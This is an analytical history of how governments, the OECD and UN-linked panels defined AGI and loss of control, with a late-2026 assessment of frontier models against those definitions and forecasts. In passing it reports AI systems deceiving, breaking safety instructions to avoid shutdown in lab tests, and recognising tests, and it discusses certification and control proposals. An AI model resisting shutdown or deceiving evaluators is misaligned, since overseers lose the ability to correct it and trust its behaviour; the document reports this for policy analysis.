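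This definition compares AI models with each other rather than with people. The governments did not explain why they preferred it to AGI, but it had advantages for a summit. Diplomats who disagreed about whether machines would ever equal people could still agree that some models were more advanced than others. Nobody could dismiss the subject as hypothetical, since some model is always the most advanced. The governments could warn of "catastrophic" harm and of problems with control without taking a position on human-level AI.

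The disadvantage is that the threshold becomes unclear over time. If "the day" means November 2023, many cheap models now count as frontier AI. If the threshold moves with the technology, a model stops counting as soon as rivals overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before. A declaration could leave this open in a way that a law could not.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim edition came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the British technology ministry's page *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (DSIT). According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), over 100 experts contributed to the next edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the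 OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, so the governments that nominated representatives are not committed to the findings.

The report covers general-purpose AI, which the experts distinguished from AGI in the 2025 edition. They noted that AGI has no universal definition but usually means a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition is easier to meet than the White House's 2016 definition because it includes AI that falls short of people at a few tasks.

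The experts gave no date for AGI. In 2025 they wrote that progress over the coming months and years could range from slow to extremely rapid. In 2026 they considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The OECD's four scenarios, published the same month, cover much the same range.

The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that existing systems were not capable of this, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but so harmful that it deserved attention. By the 2026 edition, systems still lacked the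 necessary abilities but were getting better at some of them, such as working on their own. It had also become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

This is a much better record of disagreement than the OECD's 2024 remark that AGI was "controversial". It shows ministers that some of the people who want precautions do not expect loss of control to happen. But the experts did not count how many of them held each view.

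### The Secretary-General's advisory body

The UN Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Virginia Dignum, a member of the European Commission's earlier expert group. The members had about two months to write their first report.

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) does not use the term AGI. It mentions concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" that might threaten humanity's existence, and adds that people debate whether and how to assess such threats. It later says that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control". This is a very weak claim, because it would be true whether the chance were one in a million or one in three.

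The members sorted risks by who or what they would harm, with headings for individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems and values. This scheme suits discrimination, which harms some people more than others, but not loss of control, which could harm everyone and is not on the list.

The UN AI Advisory Body called for a global emergency response capacity with "off-switches", which it estimated might take 36 months to set up. If governments had started at once, it would have been ready around the end of 2026 by that estimate. The members also argued that scientific uncertainty about risks should not paralyse governments. Participants at Asilomar in 2017 reasoned similarly, treating disagreement about AI's limits as a reason to plan.

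In their final report, which the United Nations published in September 2024, the members wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its evolution. They recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. They also wanted an exchange for AI standards that would keep a register of definitions, because standards bodies had not agreed on the meaning of terms such as fairness, safety and transparency.

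They discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one. They thought governments might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Like the White House in 2016, they did not specify how anyone would know when the risks had reached that point.

For the final report, the advisory body also surveyed more than 300 AI experts in what it called a Risk Global Pulse Check. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months, to the end of 2025. An expert who greatly feared AGI but expected it in 2030 could have reported no concern about that period, so the survey provides little evidence of what experts thought about AGI.

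### How the Council of Presidents came to convene a panel on AGI

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA) gave the fullest account of AGI of any group with "UN" in its name. It is a group of former General Assembly presidents, not a UN organ. Its members founded it in 1992, according to the dw2 blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), and revived it in October 2022, according to its draft *Bratislava Declaration* (2025).

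The idea for an AGI panel came from The Millennium Project, Jerome Glenn's think tank. It had produced a study based on interviews and "collected insights" from 55 experts in the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia. The University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* lists Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among them. "Collected" suggests that some insights came from public statements, so the 55 may not all have answered the same questions. Glenn turned the work into a book with a foreword by Ben Goertzel, whose earlier book had popularized the term AGI.

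The Council invited Glenn to speak about AGI in Seoul in the autumn of 2024 (Glenn, *Mini Trip Report Korea*, 2024). It then called for an expert panel in its own Seoul Declaration, which is separate from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), agreed by leaders of ten countries and the EU that May. AGI was only one of the Council's concerns. The Peninsula's report on the meeting, *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024), began with Gaza and Lebanon.

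The Council argued that UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others had concentrated on narrower forms of AI and that AGI had not received similar attention. This was a fair description of most of the texts it listed. But the Council also told the panel what to conclude. According to the extracts in dw2, the panel's report was to "stress the urgency of addressing AGI issues as soon as possible".

The panel's main request, for a UN General Assembly meeting on AGI, also predated the panel. By March 2025, before the panel reported, Angelica's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* had described a call for such a meeting and quoted Glenn and Stuart Russell in support. Both men then served on the panel that recommended it. The report is therefore a considered case for a position that some of its members already held, and poor evidence that a neutral group would have reached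 the same conclusion.

The nine members were:

- Jerome Glenn (United States), chair
- Renan Araujo (Brazil)
- Yoshua Bengio (Canada)
- Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea)
- Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States)
- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia)
- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), who heads The Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch
- José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica), who leads work on a draft AI treaty at the Future of Life Institute
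- Lan Xue (China)

Several of them also held roles in other groups covered in this history. Russell co-chaired the OECD's expert group, and Tallinn had served on the Secretary-General's advisory body. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes AGI as machines with "human-like cognitive abilities and self-teaching capabilities". Because of this overlap, agreement among these groups that AGI deserves attention partly reflects the opinions of the same few people.

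### A changing definition and a five-year estimate

The definition of AGI changed considerably between The Millennium Project's study, the panel, and the slides Glenn prepared for the Council a year later.

| Text | What AGI must be able to do | When it might come |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 55 experts | Handle novel situations at least as well as people | In the next few years |
| Council's Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on many novel problems, with solutions similar to or beyond human abilities | Within one to five years, according to "many" AGI experts |
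| Panel's report, 2025 | Match or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks | Within the decade |
| Glenn's slides, 2026: "early AGI" | Much the same as in the panel's report | Some say it is already here |
| Glenn's slides, 2026: "mid AGI" | Rewrite its own code, learn and improve itself repeatedly | In two to five years |

The panel dropped the Council's requirement that AGI be able to edit its own code, which made the definition much easier to satisfy. A model that matched people at law, medicine and engineering would qualify even if only its makers could change it. In 2026 Glenn restored the requirement as a second stage, after some people had begun to say the first stage was complete. His third stage, "later AGI", is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

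This affects how well the panel's forecast can be tested. If early AGI counts, the panel may already have been right. If AGI has to improve itself, as the Council first specified, the answer was still two to five years away in May 2026, compared with one to five years in 2024. Glenn's three stages help distinguish these meanings, but anyone who quotes the forecast has to specify which stage they mean.

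In the executive summary, the panel attributed its date for AGI to "industry leaders and experts", according to the Spanish translation, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025). In slides from June, Glenn (2025) presented the claim that AGI "might well be developed within 5 Years" as the panel's own view. "Might well" expresses more confidence than the OECD's "plausible", but neither the panel nor the OECD gave a probability.

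Glenn's slides give two reasons for the estimate: companies were making the largest investments in research and development in history, and many experts use "scaling laws" to predict AGI before 2030. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers add computing power and data. They have predicted those errors fairly reliably, but using them to date AGI requires an assumption about how small the errors must be before a model can do what people do. The slides also quote a prediction that AGI would emerge "in the next five or 10 years", which NDTV attributes to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The later half of that range falls after the panel's date.

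### The risks the panel listed and what it asked for

The panel described six outcomes that it wanted the United Nations to prevent. Humans might permanently lose control of AGI. States, terrorists or criminals might use AGI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They might also use it to attack power grids, banks and hospitals. A few countries or companies might use it to gain lasting power over everyone else. AGI might threaten humanity's existence, through misuse or because it pursued goals of its own. The sixth outcome was the loss of AGI's benefits, such as cures for cancer.

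Most of these rest on an argument about competition. Countries and companies that race to build AGI put speed before safety, and each has reason to fear that if it stops, its rivals will not. Only an agreement can change that, and agreements take years to negotiate. If AGI might arrive by 2030, governments have to start negotiating before they know whether it will. This reasoning is limited but sound, and it holds even if AGI is unlikely, as long as the chance is high enough to justify preparing.

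Most of the six risks do not depend on AGI, however. A narrow system that designs viruses could help a terrorist, and ordinary automation can concentrate wealth. Loss of control is the risk that depends most on very capable AI. The panel pointed to deception and self-preservation that researchers had observed in existing models, and argued that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing loss of control with high confidence.

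The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider four measures there:

1. A global observatory would follow research relevant to AGI and give governments early warnings.
2. A certification system would check that an AGI was secure, under control and not deceptive.
3. A framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols to manage the risks. It would also sort AGI into risk tiers and define red lines.
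4. A study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The observatory is the easiest to justify because it costs little and would help even if AGI never arrived. Certification is the hardest because inspectors would have to show that a machine was not deceiving them, and the International AI Safety Report found that models were getting better at recognising tests. The comparison with the IAEA is also limited because its inspectors can weigh uranium, but weighing would not reveal that a thief had copied an AI model onto a set of hard drives. The panel acknowledged that governing AGI would be far more complex than governing nuclear energy.

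The convention would also need a more precise definition than the panel's, because a government cannot determine from the phrase "diverse cognitive tasks" when its obligations begin. The proposed risk tiers and red lines could mark that point, since a treaty could limit self-improvement, for example, without settling whether the machine was AGI.

### What became of the requests

The panel's report became public on 28 May 2025. Like NDTV's coverage, Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* credited the warning to the United Nations and did not mention the Council in its headline.

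The Council submitted the report to the president of the Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Both deal with AI in general, and the Secretary-General's advisory body had recommended them in 2024, before the AGI panel existed, so their creation is not evidence of that panel's influence.

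Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's next president, launched the dialogue in September 2025. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025), she named three challenges: the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, rules that are too slow, and AI's high energy demand. She did not mention AGI in the remarks, but according to The Millennium Project, she discussed it with the Council at a dinner where the guests also talked about giving the new scientific panel a working group on AGI.

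That November, Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, urged people to write to their foreign ministers and hoped to have a UN agency and national licensing within three years. An open letter issued through the Club of Rome, an association concerned with global problems, repeated the call for a special session, and Fucsko (2026), in *A Necessary Precaution*, was still arguing for one in March 2026. In May, Glenn listed the session among topics for the Council to discuss, as something member states might request. By then the session had not been held and the working group had not been formed.

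### The UN's Scientific Panel

The Assembly's scientific panel has 40 members from 37 countries. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members started in February 2026 and wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about a month and a half. They serve in a personal capacity, and according to a notice, the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. The panel still has a firmer link to governments than the Council's panel does, because the Assembly voted to establish it.

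The report is mainly about general-purpose AI, and the term AGI appears once in its body. The members write that the meaning of "AI" has shifted over time, from early symbolic programs to machine learning and "sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". They do not define either term or estimate when such a machine might exist.

The members nevertheless discuss much of what people fear from AGI. As developers give AI agents more freedom, they write, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly", and current oversight methods cannot adequately manage it. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control harder. The members also list agents that organise and improve themselves as a possible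 long-term development, without adding a caveat. Self-improving AI was one of the European expert group's disputed examples in 2018.

The report also shows that some dangers depend little on whether a system is called AGI. The members describe how AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers limited access to these models because attackers could use the same skill against critical infrastructure. This danger is close to the third on the Council panel's list, and it appeared while people still disagreed about whether AGI had been reached.

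In a message that Glenn quoted in May 2026, Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI and said that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and human rights. He predicted that the report would mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. He attributed the resistance to members with ties to industry, but also to "ordinary academics". Two months later, loss of control was the first item in the report's section on AI agents.

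The need for agreement probably explains why AGI is nearly absent from the findings. At the launch briefing on 1 July, which the United Nations transcribed, Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested ones had required the most evidence. A forecast for AGI would have had little chance of winning that agreement, so its absence does not necessarily mean that the panel thinks AGI is far off. The Assembly also confined the panel to non-military matters, so the panel cannot assess the autonomous weapons that the Council's panel feared. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

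### What governments called it in late 2026

Governments, meanwhile, had begun to use "superintelligence," a stronger term than AGI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Governments can discuss superintelligence without deciding whether machines have reached the human level.

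Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. It therefore has little authority for now.

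On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Human control was also one of the principles Japan took to the G7 in 2016. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

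## The early definitions and timing judgements tested against AI in 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest public AI models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released only weeks earlier. They satisfy the ISO/IEC definition of AGI, come close to satisfying the OECD's, and fall short of the American and European ones.

### What the models can and cannot do

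The models do best on problems whose answers can be checked. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

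Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists other results from pre-release testing. The new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When the test came out in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%.

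GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In that test, the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

Paid work is harder for AI agents. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often reviewers find the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Progress has been very fast, but Fable still fails on most of the projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard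 Epoch sets for its employees.

The clearest weakness is in open-ended research, where no program can score the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

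The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They spent less than half of their model budget. When automatic reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats but didn't change direction.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are also a tiny sample, and the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are no longer the best. But there is similar evidence for a newer model. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and found that it was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

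There is less evidence about physical work. Fable 5.2 can move things only through a robot. Anthropic mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", but that could still fall far short of being able to clean a kitchen. The OECD's ratings of 2 out of 5 for manipulation and robotic intelligence date from November 2024.

### The definitions, criterion by criterion

| Definition | Criterion | Mark | Evidence |
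|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Apparently intelligent behaviour | Met | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam |
| | As advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks | Not met | Professional standard on only 41.3% of freelance projects; below Epoch's standard for employees |
| OECD, 2019 | Generalising across cognitive functions | Met | One model does mathematics, games and computer work |
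| | Strong associative memory | Met | Wide recall on Humanity's Last Exam; even a database passes a simple test |
| | Judgement | Not met | Research agents misjudged what was worth publishing |
| | Decision making | Met | Agents choose their own steps on OSWorld 2.0 |
| | Multifaceted problems | Met | Three working electronic devices |
| | Forming concepts | Met | Worked out unstated rules in ARC-AGI-3 |
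| | Learning from reading or experience | Met | The same games; the OECD did not require the learning to last |
| | Perceiving its surroundings | Met | Finds its way around a computer screen |
| | Perceiving itself | Untestable | Could mean anything from sensing a robot arm to consciousness |
| | Inventiveness and creativity | Met | Two open problems in black hole physics |
| | Anticipating events | Met | Deep Blue already did this in chess |
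| | Reacting to the unexpected | Met | "React" requires very little |
| European expert group, 2018 | Most activities that humans can do | Not met | No sign of general ability in physical work |
| ISO/IEC, 2022 | A broad range of tasks | Met | Mathematics, programming, design and computer use |
| | Satisfactory performance | Met | High scores on most of these, with no human standard to reach |

Some of these marks are debatable. The evidence comes from several models, while each definition describes a single system. Combining evidence matters less here than it did in the OECD's ratings, which combined a board-game program with a robot dog, because Fable and Astra are both general models with similar abilities. But anyone declaring one of them AGI should test that model on everything.

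The mark for judgement is the least certain, because it depends on two research papers written by older models and the OECD never specified how good the judgement had to be. Most adults would also misjudge what a leading AI conference will publish. If everyday good sense is enough, the models probably pass, and the only remaining obstacle on the OECD's list is a criterion that nobody can test.

AI has a stronger claim to creativity, but there is evidence against that too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, describes an experiment with earlier models in which judges found a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on researchers' ideas higher. Judging ideas before anyone tries them can therefore overstate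 their creativity. The black hole results are better evidence because the model solved open problems.

The American definition depends on who counts as "a person". The Remote Labor Index compares AI with professionals, and an ordinary adult would fail most of its projects too. The models outscore an ordinary adult on most written tests, but they still lack the lasting learning that Hobbs described, which lets nearly everyone learn a job over several months and remember it. The definition covers the full range of cognitive tasks, so this gap alone means the models don't meet it.

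The European verdict depends on counting physical activities. If only work at a computer counted, the answer would be close.

Fable 5.2 can meet the ISO/IEC definition, but chatbots from several years ago probably could have too, so governments can't use it to learn much about what has changed.

Whether AI in 2026 counts as AGI therefore depends on the type of definition. It meets the breadth definition, nearly meets the ability list, and does not meet the two human-comparison definitions. Better models could meet the American human-comparison definition within a year or two, but meeting the European one may require better robots.

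The signs of progress towards general AI that researchers gave the White House in 2016 are arguably more informative than any of the four definitions. One was a single method that could replace several, and large models now translate, describe images and play games they have never seen. Another was transfer learning, which current models do routinely. The third, a housecleaning robot, has not been achieved.

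### Which timing judgements were wrong?

| Judgement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House, 2016: no General AI "for at least decades" | Open until 2036 |
| OECD, 2016: AGI "in a more distant future" | Too vague to be wrong |
| UNIDIR, 2018: "no danger" of superintelligence in the near term | Right so far |
| European expert group, 2018: self-improving AGI in "the very distant future" | Open, but looking doubtful |
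| OECD, 2019: AGI "perhaps sometime during the 21st century" | Too vague to be wrong |
| Bryson: gains from mining human culture would soon level off | Wrong, at least in mathematics |

None of the official judgements about AGI has proved wrong by its own definition. The White House's judgement is already wrong under the ISO/IEC definition, but that test is unfair because the National Science and Technology Council had something much more demanding in mind. The council's "decades" must mean at least two, so it will have been right if no machine meets its definition before October 2036.

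The covering letter's judgement that General AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years is a probability, so a single outcome cannot prove it wrong, but it can be scored. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose "very unlikely" meant 5%. If General AI arrives by 2036, the letter's score is (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90. If it does not, the score is 0.0025. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

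Some of the council's reasoning has held up less well than its timing estimate. It thought engineers could not turn solutions to narrow problems into general ones, and researchers told it there was "no clear path toward General AI". Training large models on text and then rewarding them for good answers has since made AI much more general, whether or not these methods can produce general AI.

But the council also warned against inferring broad ability from success at one task, and that warning still holds. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet the latest Claude fails at more than half of ordinary freelance projects.

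The OECD's 2019 estimate cannot fail. Any date up to 2100 fits it, and if AGI never arrives, the OECD did write "perhaps".

The European group's phrase "very distant future" is more open to challenge. It referred to AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision, which does not exist. But AI already speeds up the work of building AI, and some forecasters expect it to take over that work completely within about ten years of the group's draft, which few people would call very distant.

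Bryson expected machines to improve more slowly once they reached the limit of existing human knowledge, but in mathematics they have already passed that limit. Her argument may hold up better in fields where discoveries require slow experiments, because a computer cannot check whether a drug works the way it checks a proof.

### Current forecasts

The most aggressive detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For cognitive work, that standard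 is more demanding than the White House's definition, so if AI met it by then, the "at least decades" judgement would be wrong by more than eight years.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate 80% of a doubling proportionally, as 2^0.8, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. As recently as August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

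METR is very uncertain about its estimate, though, and would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and at the low end there would be much less reason to move the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues also extend several trends. A straight-line projection of recent progress has the superhuman researcher arriving in July or September 2027, while a projection based on how much help staff say they get from AI gives mid-2028. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic and some depend on the same METR estimate, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

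*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the estimate to about 75%.

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The National Science and Technology Council reported in 2016 that the recent pace of improvement had surprised experts. On a popular image recognition test where people had an error rate of 5%, the best AI's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. AI has since improved even faster at mathematics. When FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, came out in late 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the test's hardest level, according to OpenAI.

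This should make governments more suspicious of late dates for AGI than the White House was in 2016, when the best-known failed predictions had set dates that were too early. It does not show that AGI is close, because AI has improved fastest on problems like FrontierMath's, whose answers a program can check. A forecaster who underestimated progress on those problems could still overestimate it in nursing or scientific judgement.

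Two founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, have given similar dates for AGI but define it differently. Legg has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. He means "minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of cognitive work people typically can. Hassabis has given a date of around 2030 for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. This is a far higher standard than Legg's, since Einstein is the only person famous for having done that.

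Others have also brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many sceptics remain.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's effects to come more slowly, though they don't expect its abilities to stall. They think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. If AI discovers a drug in an afternoon, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster way to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their use of "normal" includes technologies that transform society.

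They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Part of their evidence is the experiment with the two rejected papers, which all three of them helped run, so it is not independent support for their view.

That experiment and METR's estimate do not necessarily conflict, because AI can double the pace of research while people still choose the questions and recognise dead ends. The superhuman researcher would have to do those things as well, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI will acquire research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test this fairly directly by repeating their experiment with newer models on more papers. The forecast for 2027 will look much stronger if the original authors begin to accept the results, and too early if Fable 5.2 and its successors keep producing tidy engineering and poor research, even if they also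 prove many theorems.

### Is AGI a useful category for policy?

Some researchers think governments and laboratories should stop organising their plans around AGI, whenever it might come. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes several traps the term creates. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it because a general system will supposedly handle everything. The paper recommends multiple, more specific goals.

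The paper is mainly about research, but its argument applies at least as well to law. Suppose a treaty required inspections of any AGI. Under the ISO/IEC definition, dozens of companies would already be subject to inspection. Under the European group's definition, no inspections would be required until someone built a capable robot, even if software could already break into every bank. Both results would be absurd, and neither would reflect a disagreement about what the software can do.

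*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each and tests them with tasks adapted from research on human intelligence. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. People who disagree about whether AGI is close can still agree on these scores and see which ability limits a model.

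Defining AGI by scores on ten equally weighted abilities deals well with the charge of vagueness, but the separate scores are more useful than the total, which can mislead. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90%, the same as a model that was slightly weak at everything, but the first model could not remember a colleague's name from one day to the next.

Measuring AGI also doesn't settle whether a law should use the category. A regulator could not tell from a 95% score whether a model could design a virus, and a model that scored 50% might be able to design one.

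The idea of AGI is still worth keeping because some consequences of AI depend on its breadth rather than on any one dangerous skill. A worker whose task disappears can move to another, but that is much harder if AI can also do most of the alternatives. A finance ministry planning pensions for the 2040s needs some estimate of when that might happen, which bans on particular uses of AI will not provide.

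A rough definition and a range of dates are enough for this kind of planning, but legal duties should begin at abilities that someone can observe. The superhuman researcher comes closer to that standard because it concerns a particular job in a small number of companies. A government could require those companies to report how much of their research AI does without human direction, and impose stricter duties once that amount reaches a chosen level, without deciding whether the system is AGI.
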